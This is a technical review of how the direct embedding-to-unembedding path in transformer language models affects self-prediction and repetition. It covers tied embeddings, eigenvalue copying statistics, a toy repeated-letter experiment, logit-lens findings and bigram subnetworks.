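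Such a model starts out worse than one that guesses uniformly at random. Without position vectors, its loss is about 15.4 nats whenever the next token differs from the current one, compared with 10.8 for the uniform guess. Training corrects this quickly. If a token never follows itself, the gradient on its self-logit is proportional to q(a|a), which starts near 0.99 in this model and at 0.00002 in an untrained table of zeros. The initial downward push is therefore about 50,000 times as strong. A token missing from the training text also has a positive self-logit, which is relevant to whether a model can copy a token it has never seen.

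The 99% probability depends on having no layers between the embedding and unembedding. With GPT-2's usual starting weights, a single MLP layer adds a vector nearly four times as long as the embedding, which cuts the input token's own logit to about 4 and its probability to about 0.1%.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, examined what untrained transformers of full depth predict. One of their models was a 12-layer version of GPT-2 with a width of 768 and tied embeddings, but with a position encoding that adds no vector to the stream. They gave it 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded its top prediction after each. The most common prediction came first after 2.6% to 6.75% of the sequences, depending on the random seed and the sequence length. If the model had only repeated the last token, its predictions would have been spread over the vocabulary as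 evenly as the inputs, and no token would have come near 1%. So almost all the predictions of the most common token were not repeats.

Li and colleagues trace this preference mainly to the MLP layers. Their activation function treats positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the streams of unrelated sequences towards a common direction, and attention strengthens the effect. The statistic counts only predictions of the favourite token, so we can't tell from it how many of the other predictions repeated the input.

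### Raw embeddings in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

A shared matrix can still favour self-prediction after training. In an informal online exchange, one contributor multiplied GPT-2's trained embeddings by their transpose, with no layers and no normalisation. The input token almost always got the highest score. GPT-2's layers and final normalisation must therefore be what stops it from repeating every token.

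In the same test on GPT-Neo, another openly available model with tied embeddings, however, the top output was the token with the longest vector, whatever the input. Another participant traced this to a large constant offset that all of GPT-Neo's embeddings share, and reported that the embeddings looked normal after subtracting their mean. The exchange includes no counts, so the GPT-2 result can't be stated more precisely than "almost always".

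We can see why an offset has this effect by splitting each embedding into the mean m of all embeddings and a remainder r_a that belongs to the token. The score of j after a is then

e_j · e_a = |m|² + m · r_a + m · r_j + r_j · r_a

The first two terms are the same for every candidate j, so they don't affect the softmax. The third depends on the candidate but not on the input, so it is equivalent to an output bias. Only the fourth depends on both tokens. When m is long, the third term outweighs the fourth, and the same token gets the highest logit after every input. This happens in GPT-Neo. Because its input and output share one matrix, each token's logit for itself is the squared length of its embedding, but in the raw matrix the only token that gives itself the highest logit is the one that ranks first after every input.

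Offsets of this kind seem to be common in tied models. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of different tokens within each of dozens of open models. This similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was close to zero in one group of models and clearly positive, typically between 0.1 and 0.9, in the other. Nearly all the models in the positive group had tied embeddings. Guha summarises each model by the mean plus two standard deviations, which is 0.21 for the tied Qwen3-4B and 0.06 for the untied Qwen3-8B. A few tied models are in the near-zero group and some untied ones are in the positive group, so tying doesn't fully explain the difference.

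### When the two matrices are separate

Tying fixes the cosine between a token's output vector and its embedding at 1. In an untied model, training determines this cosine, so the self-logit u_a · e_a can have either sign. The cosine is usually close to zero. Guha found each token's two vectors nearly perpendicular in several untied models, and Lopardo and colleagues report average cosines of 0.012 for an untied version of the open model OLMo-1B and −0.001 for Pythia-2.8B.

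For comparison, two random directions at Pythia-2.8B's width of 2,560 typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. So on average, the raw direct path in these models scores the current token much like any other candidate. Some tokens could still have clearly positive self-logits and others clearly negative ones, since these would cancel out in the average.

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) reports an apparently different result, that the two matrices are coupled. The study combined several similarity measures into an index that is 0 for two unrelated random matrices and 1 for a tied pair. Six Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters scored between 0.23 and 0.35, with no clear trend by size.

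The two findings are compatible because Saldaña Ulloa's measures ignore rotation. If a copy of a city map is turned by 90 degrees, all the distances stay the same, but an arrow from the centre to any landmark is perpendicular to the matching arrow on the original. In the same way, W_E and W_U can place similar tokens near each other while each token's own two vectors are perpendicular. Lopardo and colleagues showed this directly by finding the best rotation of one matrix onto the other, which raised the average cosine to 0.44 in OLMo and 0.46 in Pythia. The direct path multiplies the matrices as they are, so this shared arrangement does not raise its self-logits, though layers in between could perform the rotation.

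The coupling also changes during training. In Pythia-160M, one of Saldaña Ulloa's similarity measures rose from 0.015 at the start to 0.49 after 4,000 steps, then fell to 0.21 by the final step, 143,000. W_U ended about 3.2 times as far from its starting values as W_E did.

### Which role shapes a shared matrix?

If the output matrix changes faster when the two are separate, it may also dominate when they are one. In a tied zero-layer model without normalisation, the gradient of the loss on the vector of a token k has two parts:

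∂L/∂e_k = Σ_i P(i) [q(k|i) − p(k|i)] e_i + P(k) Σ_j [q(j|k) − p(j|k)] e_j

The first part comes from k's role as a candidate for the next token. It receives a contribution at every position, because the softmax always gives every token some probability. The second part comes from k's role as the current token and receives contributions only where k occurs. In a deeper model, the second part must also pass back through all the layers before it reaches the embedding.

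Lopardo and colleagues trained OLMo-1B with tied embeddings from scratch and recorded the size of both signals over the first 1,000 steps. The output side supplied about 70% of the total and the input side about 30%. These figures compare only the signals' sizes, so they don't show how closely their directions agree.

They compared tied models with similar untied ones to see how the imbalance affects the finished matrix. They first fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other, because separately trained models use unrelated coordinates, and then averaged the cosine similarity between matching tokens. They also counted how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours two matrices share, which requires no map.

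| Tied model | Untied model | Cosine with untied output | Cosine with untied input | Neighbours shared with output | Neighbours shared with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 0.719 | 0.525 | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | 0.637 | 0.507 | 41% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | not comparable | not comparable | 71% | 37% |

The two Qwen3 models have different widths, so the first comparison isn't possible for them. In every pair, the tied matrix resembles the untied output matrix more than the untied input matrix, though in the GPT-Neo pair the difference is slight when measured by shared neighbours. Within each pair, the models also differ in ways other than tying. The OLMo models trained on different versions of a dataset, and the Qwen3 models differ in size.

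Vector lengths in the tied matrix also resemble those in the untied output matrix more than those in the untied input embeddings. After 10,000 training steps, the untied input embeddings of OLMo-1B still had nearly equal lengths, close to where they started. In both the untied output matrix and the tied matrix, length increased with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then decreased for the most common tokens. Because vector lengths determine the raw self-logits in a tied model, tokens of middling frequency have the largest self-logits, rather than the most common tokens. The length pattern probably has little to do with repetition, since the untied output matrix has it too.

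A matrix shaped for output may work poorly for input. Lopardo and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a method that reads a prediction from the stream at a chosen layer. It is a variant of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer's vector. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a linear map with an added constant, fitted to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The remaining KL divergence between the two predictions measures how much of the final prediction this method cannot recover from that layer.

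At the input, before any layer has acted, the mismatch was larger in the tied models. It was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo model and 7.0 in the untied one, 17 in GPT-Neo against 7 in Pythia, and 25 in Qwen3-4B against 12 in Qwen3-8B. The gaps between tied and untied models narrowed in later layers. They suggest that tied embeddings hold less information that a linear map can turn into the final prediction. The symmetry of the tied table cannot explain the gaps, because the fitted map sits between the two uses of the matrix and breaks the symmetry. Lopardo and colleagues caution that later layers may make up for the difference in embeddings, so it need not harm the model's output.

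They also tried to shift the balance toward the input side by training OLMo-1B with tied embeddings again, this time multiplying the input side's gradients by five. They stopped after 10,000 steps. Compared with an unmodified run, the matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text worsened slightly, from 35.7 to 36.6, and the other benchmark results were mixed.

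Lopardo and colleagues take this as causal evidence that gradient imbalance shapes the matrix. The changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from one run per setting. If the original 70:30 split otherwise held, a fivefold increase would have made the input side about twice as strong as the output side, yet the matrix still resembled the output matrix far more. The comparison with the input matrix is also weak because, by the author's estimate, aligning two unrelated random matrices of OLMo-1B's shape already gives an average cosine of 0.17 to 0.20, only slightly below the 0.216 observed. At that stage the untied input matrix was still so close to its random start that it had hardly any structure for the tied one to resemble. The evidence that tied matrices end up like output matrices is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that gradient size is the main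 reason.

The published comparisons also don't settle whether tying makes a model worse overall. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment on multilingual models in which separate matrices raised the average benchmark score from 62.3 to 62.7. Luo and colleagues found a small difference the other way. Giving their 142-million-parameter transformer a separate output matrix added 39 million parameters and raised the loss by 0.0064 nats, again in a single run.

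## Does the direct path of a small trained model favour repetition or prevent it?

When a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, training can push its self-logits up or down. In an informal experiment on short sequences of letters, the direct paths of three small models all discouraged a letter from following itself, even though such repeats were exactly as common in the data as any other pair of letters. For small models trained on ordinary text, published work describes some pairs of different tokens that the direct path links, but not its effect on repeats.

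### Reading copying from a matrix

W_U W_E has too many entries to inspect one by one. Elhage and colleagues discuss several ways to summarise such a table. They worked with OV circuits because they were looking for attention heads that copy, but the same measures apply to any table that turns tokens into next-token scores, including the direct path.

The simplest measure is the average self-logit, which is the mean of the diagonal. If it is positive after centring, tokens tend to raise their own scores. A stricter measure is the share of tokens that raise their own score more than any other token's. A looser version counts every token that is among the few it raises most, so a word still counts if it raises its capitalised form more than itself. The same ranking can also show the opposite of copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that in one head of GPT-2 Small, 84.70% of tokens have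 their own entry among the ten lowest in their column.

Elhage and colleagues settled on a statistic based on eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. For a table of token scores, v stands for a mixture of tokens, such as singular nouns with positive weights and plural nouns with negative ones. If λ is positive, feeding in the mixture raises the scores of that same mixture, and if λ is negative it lowers them. The statistic is

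c = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score c equals +1 when every nonzero eigenvalue is positive and −1 when every one is negative. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so it scores near zero. The numerator equals the sum of the diagonal, so c has the same sign as the average self-logit. Calculating c takes little computation because the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. For a vocabulary of 4,096 and a width of 256, the 256 × 256 matrix W_E W_U can replace the 4,096 × 4,096 table.

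Some eigenvalues may be complex numbers, a + bi, with absolute value √(a² + b²). They come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. Complex eigenvalues typically appear when tokens raise one another's scores in a cycle. If A raises only B, B raises only C, and so on until Z raises A, the 26 eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a circle around zero, so c is 0.

A score near zero can also result from strong effects that cancel. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, applied the statistic to the matrix that determines where one attention head attends. The matrix's main eigenvalues were about −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i, and c was −0.06. In the four-token language from earlier, three of the four centred self-logits are positive, but all four sum to almost zero, so c is about 0.01.

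Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that every token copies itself. Take a language of two tokens with this table, where columns again stand for the current token and rows for the next one:

M = [[−1, −4], [2, 5]]

The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, 4, and their product is the determinant, 3, so they are 1 and 3, and c is +1. But after the first token, a repeat scores −1 and the other token scores 2, so the model predicts a repeat with a probability of only about 5%.

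This can happen because the eigenvectors, (2, −1) for the eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) for the eigenvalue 3, point in nearly the same direction, about 18 degrees apart. The first token, (1, 0), is the first eigenvector minus the second. M leaves (2, −1) unchanged but triples the subtracted vector, (1, −1), so the result is (2, −1) − (3, −3) = (−1, 2). Elhage and colleagues warn of such cases and say that a matrix with positive eigenvalues is "copying on average". Here the self-logits are −1 for the first token and 5 for the second, so their average is positive.

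If a model has tied embeddings, c is +1 for its raw direct path whatever the model has learned. The table is then W_E^T W_E, and any eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ satisfies λ|v|² = |W_E v|², so λ can't be negative. The earlier example with "San" and "Francisco" also scores +1, although the model usually predicts "Francisco" after "San".

The statistic also does not measure how strongly a table favours or discourages repetition. Dividing every score in a table by 100 divides every eigenvalue by 100 but leaves c unchanged, so a table that barely discourages repetition can still score −1.

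### A task built from repeated blocks

The letter experiment used sequences of 24 letters, each made of a random block of six letters repeated four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. The first six letters are unpredictable. After that, each letter is the same as the one six places earlier.

The experimenter trained three transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers, biases or normalisation. Each had a width of 32 and four heads per layer. The first had one attention layer, the second had two, and the third had one layer with smeared keys, which let a head search for positions by the letter just before them. Position information entered only the attention calculation, so the direct path depended only on the current letter. In all three models, the eigenvalue statistic of the direct path was very close to −1.

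This task avoids most of the statistic's weaknesses. Every letter plays the same role in the data, so the self-logits should differ only because of noise in training. The centred table should then have one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else, which gives it 25 equal eigenvalues and one zero. A score of −1 means the shared eigenvalue is negative and each letter lowers its own logit. The model's width can't explain the result, since 32 dimensions are enough to set every entry of a 26-letter table independently. How strongly the letters lower their own logits remains unknown.

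From the weights, the experimenter predicted that the models would do badly on sequences made of doubled letters, such as AABBCC repeated four times. These sequences obey the rule of the task and belong to the training distribution. The losses, in nats per letter, rose as predicted in the two models for which the experimenter reported them:

| Model | Random sequences | Sequences of doubled letters |
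|---|---|---|
| One layer with smeared keys | 1.24 | 2.31 |
| Two layers | 1.40 | 2.31 |

A perfect model would have an average loss of about 0.8 nats per letter on both kinds of sequence, because only the first six of the 24 letters are unpredictable, with a loss of ln 26, or 3.26 nats, each. Blocks of three doubled letters are rare, about one in 17,600. But training ran for 10,000 steps with 256 sequences each, so if every sequence was newly drawn, each model was trained on roughly 150 such blocks. About 21% of all blocks have at least one doubled letter, counting those that start and end with the same letter, since those two letters meet when the block repeats.

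If the whole increase fell on the 12 places where a letter repeats, it would be about two nats at each, or a probability about seven times lower than on an ordinary step. The direct path probably doesn't account for all of this, because some attention heads in both models also lower the scores of recent letters, including the current one.

Doubled letters also make the next letter ambiguous for a head that only looks up what followed the current letter before. It will find both A and B after A, so the best it can do is give each a probability of 50%. This alone adds 0.69 nats to the loss on each of the 18 predictable letters, or 0.52 averaged over the sequence, which is about half of the observed increase. A head that also uses position can avoid this extra loss. The experimenter's successful prediction is still good evidence that the models discourage repeats, but we can't tell from the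 size of the increase how much of it the direct path causes.

### Why the sign is negative

The bigram table for these sequences is flat, because each letter is followed by itself one time in 26 and by every other letter equally often. A zero-layer model trained on them would therefore learn equal scores for all letters, with self-logits neither high nor low. The experimenter attributes the negative sign to a letter following itself only one time in 26, but that rate can't explain it, so the sign must depend on what the attention heads do.

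In the plain one-layer model, the experimenter found that the heads copy roughly the last ten letters, favouring the most recent, while the direct path makes a repeat of the current letter less likely. The experimenter doesn't say in the write-up that the copying causes the direct path to do this, but the gradient on the self-logits suggests that it does. An OV circuit gives a letter the same boost wherever the head finds it, so heads that attend broadly to recent letters also raise the logit of the current letter, which is seldom the next one. The model then overestimates repetition, and training lowers the self-logits until the average predicted rate of repetition matches the actual rate.

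A simplified case gives an idea of the size. Suppose that the heads raise all six letters of the block equally and so strongly that the other 20 letters get almost no probability. Without a direct path, the current letter gets 1/6, or 17%, but it should get 1/26, or about 4%. Let the direct path add d to the current letter's score and nothing to the others. Ignoring the extra attention that a doubled letter attracts, the right average requires

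exp(d) / (exp(d) + 5) = 1/26

so exp(d) = 0.2 and d is about −1.6. The correction gains about 0.14 nats whenever the next letter differs from the current one and costs about 1.47 nats when it is the same. Since the first case is 25 times as common, the model gains 0.08 nats per letter on balance.

The direct path has to apply the same correction every time a letter appears. In a block with no doubled letters, a correction of −1.6 is too weak, because the current letter never comes next but still gets 4% probability. In AABBCC, the same correction is too strong half the time, when the next letter repeats the current one.

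Attention heads could avoid the problem by ignoring the current position, and the other two models partly work this way. In the model with smeared keys, two heads copy the letter from five places before the current one, and the other two lower the scores of the last few letters. In the two-layer model, all the first-layer heads lower the scores of recent letters. The direct path is therefore one of several parts that discourage repetition in these models, so the idea that it cancels an excess fits them less well than it fits the plain one-layer model. The direct path may still correct for heads that attend slightly to the wrong positions, but the experiment didn't test this.

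We can also learn little about how a model copies from a direct path score of −1. The experimenter gave the smeared-key and two-layer models two different six-letter blocks, such as XYZRST then ABCDEF, and measured how well each model predicted two possible 12-letter continuations. The smeared-key model predicted a repeat of the later block slightly better, with a loss of 0.73 against 0.99 for the earlier block. The two-layer model predicted a repeat of the earlier block much better, with a loss of 0.73 against 6.42 for the later block. The models differed in this way even though their direct paths had almost the same score and their losses on ordinary sequences were fairly close.

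### Leftovers in language

In the letter task, no pair of tokens is more common than any other, so the direct path has no particular pairs to store and can only correct the heads. English has a huge number of common pairs that the direct path can store. Elhage and colleagues give "Obama" after "Barack" as an example of what it often supplies, but that pair is an off-diagonal entry, so it doesn't show whether "Barack" raises or lowers its own score.

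The correction should be less necessary in language. In Elhage and colleagues' one-layer language models, copying heads attend mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next. Most words rarely follow themselves, so these heads should give little attention to the current word, leaving the direct path little to correct.

Ruling out one candidate also helps less when there are many. With six equally likely letters, eliminating one gains ln(6/5), or 0.18 nats. With 1,000 equally likely words, the gain is 0.001 nats. The experimenter similarly guessed that some heads in the letter models specialise in lowering recent letters because four heads can make a difference by eliminating letters from a block of six, but hardly any among tens of thousands of tokens.

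In some tasks the self-logits don't matter. Adhikari's models received two names, then one of them again, then a marker, and had to predict the name that appeared only once. After "John Mary Mary" and the marker, the answer is "John". The vocabulary had six names and two markers, and the training loss included only the prediction after the final marker.

At that point the current token is always the same marker, so the direct path adds the same scores to every sequence. A zero-layer model gave each of the six names about 16.7%. One attention head narrowed the choice to the two names in the sequence, at about 50% each, and two heads in a single layer solved the task perfectly. W_U W_E still contains a self-logit for "John", but no prediction that counts in training uses it. Its sign would depend on what the two matrices learned in order to work with the attention heads, and applying the eigenvalue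 statistic to the whole table would mix these unused entries with the ones that affect the output.

### Large weights with little effect

In a language model with a narrow residual stream, compression adds another kind of misleading entry. For example, the model that Turner, Wu and Batson studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has a large direct-path weight from "IN" to "utions", a pair that never appears in the training text.

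They found the weight while tracing how the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", where "E" has to follow "IN". The direct path, including its position vector, scored " Mrs" highest, attention scored "ely" highest, and the MLP scored "ATION" highest. But all three scored "E" fairly highly, and it had the highest total when the model added the scores. The direct path's top prediction alone is therefore almost no guide to what the model does after "IN".

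In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) show how such weights arise in a case that closely resembles the direct path. They trained a small network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and reproduce them. Its effective weights are W^T W, the same form as the direct path of a tied model. The diagonal entries copy each feature to its own output, while the off-diagonal entries cause interference between features. The off-diagonal entries can't all be zero, because 100 directions can't all be at right angles in 20 dimensions.

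Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers call their results preliminary, but the comparison suggests testing self-logits by training the same model several times and seeing which signs persist. The letter experiment comes close to this, since three models with different attention layers all scored near −1.

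Interference should also affect the average of the diagonal less than its individual entries. If the errors in 4,096 self-logits are independent and centred on zero, the error in their mean is 64 times smaller than a typical single error. The average could therefore show a general tendency for or against repetition even when the self-logits of particular tokens are unreliable.

To separate useful weights from interference, Turner, Wu and Batson measured two things. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities change when it is absent. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a direct-path weight w from token a to token j, the effectiveness is

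½ · w² · P(a) · average of q_j (1 − q_j)

where P(a) is again the frequency of a, q_j is the full model's probability for j, and the average runs over the places where a is the current token. A large weight can have almost no effect if the other paths keep q_j near zero, and this is what happens to "utions". Sorted by effectiveness, the top weights from "IN" lead to capital letters that continue a word, with "T" first and "E" second.

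The researchers expanded the network's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights connecting tokens, positions, MLP features and next-token scores. About 21 million of these belong to the direct path. They then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 45% raised the loss by only 0.0001 nats, removing 70% raised it by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. With 99% removed, the model performed much worse.

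These figures pool every kind of weight, so they don't show how much of the direct path is dispensable. Many of the remaining weights are also useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, but keeping just an estimated 2.43% of all weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, and keeping an estimated 13.6% would preserve 99%.

They report no results for same-token weights. The diagonal has 4,096 of the 331 million entries, so a uniform random sample of 7,765 entries would have only about a 10% chance of including any from the diagonal.

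Their exact formula for helpfulness nevertheless shows when a negative self-logit would lower the loss. Suppose the direct path lowers a token's own score by 5, and the full model gives a repeat a probability of 0.01%. Removing the negative self-logit would raise that probability to about 1.5%. The loss would then rise by 0.0146 nats when a different token comes next and fall by about 5 nats when the same token does. The negative self-logit therefore helps if the token is immediately repeated in fewer than about one in 340 of its occurrences. At the rate of 0.01% that Timm counted for words in the Quran, it would lower the loss by about 0.014 nats per occurrence on average.

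The effectiveness estimate gives 0.00125 nats per occurrence for the same weight, about a tenth of the actual change in the output probabilities, because it assumes that removing a weight changes the scores only slightly. Pruning by effectiveness could therefore discard self-logits that prevent repetition. In Turner, Wu and Batson's comparison, effectiveness was a far better guide to pruning than raw size for every group of weights except the negative weights from MLP features to next-token scores.

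## What happens to the current token's own signal in larger models?

In GPT-2, the current token stops being a leading prediction almost immediately after the first layer. In two other language models, it remains the top prediction through more than half of the layers. All of these models have the direct path, so how long the current token stays on top depends on the strength of that path and on what the layers add.

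### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The logit lens takes the residual stream after some middle layer and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to it, as if the remaining layers added nothing. If h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, then

lens logits at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The lens shows the direct path alone before the first layer and the model's actual prediction after the last layer.

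The stream is a sum, so the lens logits are too. Leaving aside position vectors and the learned gain and shift of the normalisation, they are

(1/σ_ℓ) · [ W_U W_E x + Σ_{i≤ℓ} W_U F^i ]

where F^i is the output of layer i and σ_ℓ is the spread of the stream. The direct path's term, W_U W_E x, never leaves this sum. But the layers can lengthen the stream, so that normalisation scales the term down, and they can raise the scores of other tokens. They can also write a vector that points away from the current token's output vector, which cancels part of its self-logit. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, distinguish this last case, in which the model explicitly removes the token's identity, from the case in which useful updates for the next token merely leave it "buried".

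In the untrained tied model of GPT-2's smallest size, the normalised embedding gives the current token a logit of 15.4. If the layers add a perpendicular vector five times as long as the embedding, normalisation cuts that logit to 15.4/√26, or about 3.0. If they also cancel 80% of the embedding, the logit falls to about 0.6. Cancelling 80% of the embedding without adding anything else would leave the logit at 15.4, because normalisation would scale the remainder back up to the same length.

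### The input token in GPT-2

The model in *interpreting GPT* was the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a shared embedding matrix. Its raw embeddings predict almost nothing but the input token. After the first few layers, however, the lens's top predictions almost never resembled the input. They were sometimes nonsense and sometimes simple guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. After "model with 175", for example, one early guess was "million". Later layers gradually improved the guesses.

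This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected a gradual change from early layers that look like the input to late layers that look like the output, since a residual layer can easily leave the stream nearly unchanged. But when nostalgebraist compared each layer's prediction with the final one by KL divergence, the prediction jumped closer to the output once, after the first layer, and then changed smoothly.

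Commenters pointed out that this comparison measures how close each layer is to the output, which is different from how far it is from the input. The post's addendum therefore compares each layer with the input instead. Before the first layer, the lens gives nearly all the probability to the input token a, so the divergence is approximately

KL(input ‖ layer ℓ) ≈ − log q_ℓ(a)

where q_ℓ(a) is the probability of a at layer ℓ. This number also jumped after the first layer, but far less. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands among 50,257 candidates. Rank 1,000 is still within the top 2%, so the first layer weakens the token's score without bringing it down to the level of a typical token.

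How well a token kept its rank depended on where it appeared. In one passage, the ranks of three commas changed very differently across the layers. The direct path gives every comma the same scores, apart from the effects of the position vector and the normalisation, so most of this difference probably comes from what the layers added.

The word "plasma" kept an unusually high rank at its first appearance in a passage that later repeated it. In the post, nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" were not well preserved at their first appearance in another passage. These are too few passages to settle whether the guess is right.

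### Models whose middle layers predict the input

The fading seen in GPT-2 is not universal. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied the logit lens to several model families. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In their example from BLOOM-560M, the input token got a very high probability at many layers and positions.

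Weight tying can't fully explain this, because GPT-2 is also tied and its early layers behave differently. The lens also doesn't show that the direct path is solely responsible, because it decodes the whole residual stream, and the input token could also rank first because early layers write its direction into the stream again. A top rank in a middle layer doesn't mean that the model outputs a repeat, since the lens skips all later layers.

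Leaving out those layers can distort the result. If their average output is far from zero, the lens removes a constant that the final prediction depends on. Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits, the smallest difference they quote. The directions that carry information also change from layer to layer, so the final unembedding may decode an early layer incorrectly.

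The tuned lens addresses this problem by passing the stream through a fitted linear map before the unembedding. Its predictions had much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens, including in BLOOM-560M.

The tuned lens is less useful for testing whether the input token still raises the probability of its own repetition. Its trained map can turn a strong signal for the current token into a prediction of the tokens that usually follow it. Chang and Bergen placed such a map directly between the embedding and unembedding of Pythia-1B, with no layers in between, and its losses on individual tokens correlated at 0.936 with those of bigram predictions. They conclude that the logit lens misses many intermediate predictions in early layers, while the tuned lens may report predictions that the model never makes.

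Later work on newer models mostly reports that early layers are hard to read. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that the logit lens gave less interpretable tokens in Llama's early layers than from the middle layers onwards. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominated the top predictions from early layers. The study's likely explanation is that the lens fails to decode these layers, and its errors mostly fall in this group because it contains tens of thousands of tokens.

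These results neither confirm nor contradict the pattern in BLOOM and OPT. Measuring how common the pattern is would require counting how often the input token ranks first at each layer across many recent models, and no such count seems to be available.

### Bigram predictions and the first MLP

The jump after GPT-2's first layer suggests that this layer turns the current token into a first guess at the next one. Chang and Bergen test this idea at the level of individual weights by searching for bigram subnetworks.

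They froze a trained model and gave each weight outside the embeddings and normalisation an adjustable number m. The sigmoid function turns m into a mask between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight. The search then adjusts the masks to minimise

cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model's predictions) + λ · (average mask)

The first term rewards predictions that match the bigram table, and the second rewards switching weights off. A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. The sigmoid becomes steeper by a factor of 1.001 at each step of the search. At the start, m = 0.1 gives a mask value of about 0.52. After 5,000 steps, it gives nearly 1 and m = −0.1 gives nearly 0, so each weight ends up either kept or removed.

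They did this for eight models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, with up to a billion parameters. They scored each subnetwork by correlating its surprisal (the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next) with the surprisal under true bigram probabilities. The best subnetworks had correlations of 0.961 to 0.987, compared with 0.582 to 0.737 for the full models.

In the final Pythia-1B model, 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights were in MLP layers, with the largest share in the first, and 17.9% were in attention layers. Most of its attention weights were in the matrices that determine what a head writes, rather than which tokens it attends to. This fits bigram prediction, which uses only the current token.

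Because the search always kept W_E and W_U intact, every subnetwork contained the complete direct path. Chang and Bergen therefore also tested the direct path alone, by setting all other weights except the normalisation weights to zero.

| Model | Full model | Bigram subnetwork | Embeddings alone | Embeddings with a linear map between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.305 | 0.615 |
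| Pythia-1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.987 | 0.680 | 0.921 |

The numbers are correlations with bigram surprisal. The direct path alone has a much lower correlation than the subnetworks, so most of the match depends on what the layers do to the embedding. Even 0.68 may overstate how many token pairs the direct path stores, because a model that gives common tokens a high probability will partly match a bigram model even if it stores nothing about which tokens follow which. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model whose surprisals were all three times too large could still score 1. These figures also don't measure how often the direct path alone would predict a repeat.

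The last column shows that the embeddings of Pythia-1B and the retrained GPT-2 small contain a great deal of information about which tokens are likely to come next. W_U can't use this information directly, but a linear map can move it into directions that W_U can use. In these models, the first MLP seems to do much of this conversion.

Finding a subnetwork is weak evidence for this by itself, because the search is powerful. When Chang and Bergen replaced all the layers of Pythia-1B with random weights and kept only the trained embeddings, the search still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986. When the embeddings were random too, the highest correlation was 0.896. A successful search therefore reflects the trained embeddings as much as the trained layers.

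Removing the subnetwork from the full model gives stronger evidence. In Pythia-1B, the subnetwork contains only 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings, but deleting it raised the loss about as much as deleting a set more than five times as large that had been chosen to preserve the full model's predictions. Deleting a random set of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. The bigram subnetwork and the larger set also shared 15.3 times as many weights as expected by chance.

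Without its bigram subnetwork, a model repeated a single frequent token. Given "This is a sentence that", GPT-2 large continued with only newlines. This sample gives little reason to think the direct path took over once the first MLP no longer suppressed it, even though the deletion left W_E and W_U untouched. Copying the current token would have produced another "that" first. After the first newline, we can't tell copying from a constant preference for newlines.

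The lens results are also consistent with a measurement of how far the first layer rotates the stream. For each layer, Chang and Bergen used 128,000 tokens to fit one linear map from the stream back to the input embeddings and another from the stream forward to the final stream. The angle of each complex eigenvalue of these maps measures a rotation. The angles are 0 degrees if a map only stretches vectors and 90 degrees if it makes a quarter turn.

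In GPT-2 large, the first layer raised the median rotation back to the input from 0 to 56.2 degrees and lowered the median rotation to the output from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, about a third of the way to the output. The bigram subnetworks reproduced much of this pattern. In Pythia-160M's bigram subnetwork, the first layer raised the angle to the input from 0 to 47.0 degrees and lowered the angle to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks of the same size showed this pattern much less.

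The angles show that the token's representation changes direction. They don't measure how much of the original embedding later layers can still use, because a rotation alone is reversible and loses no information.

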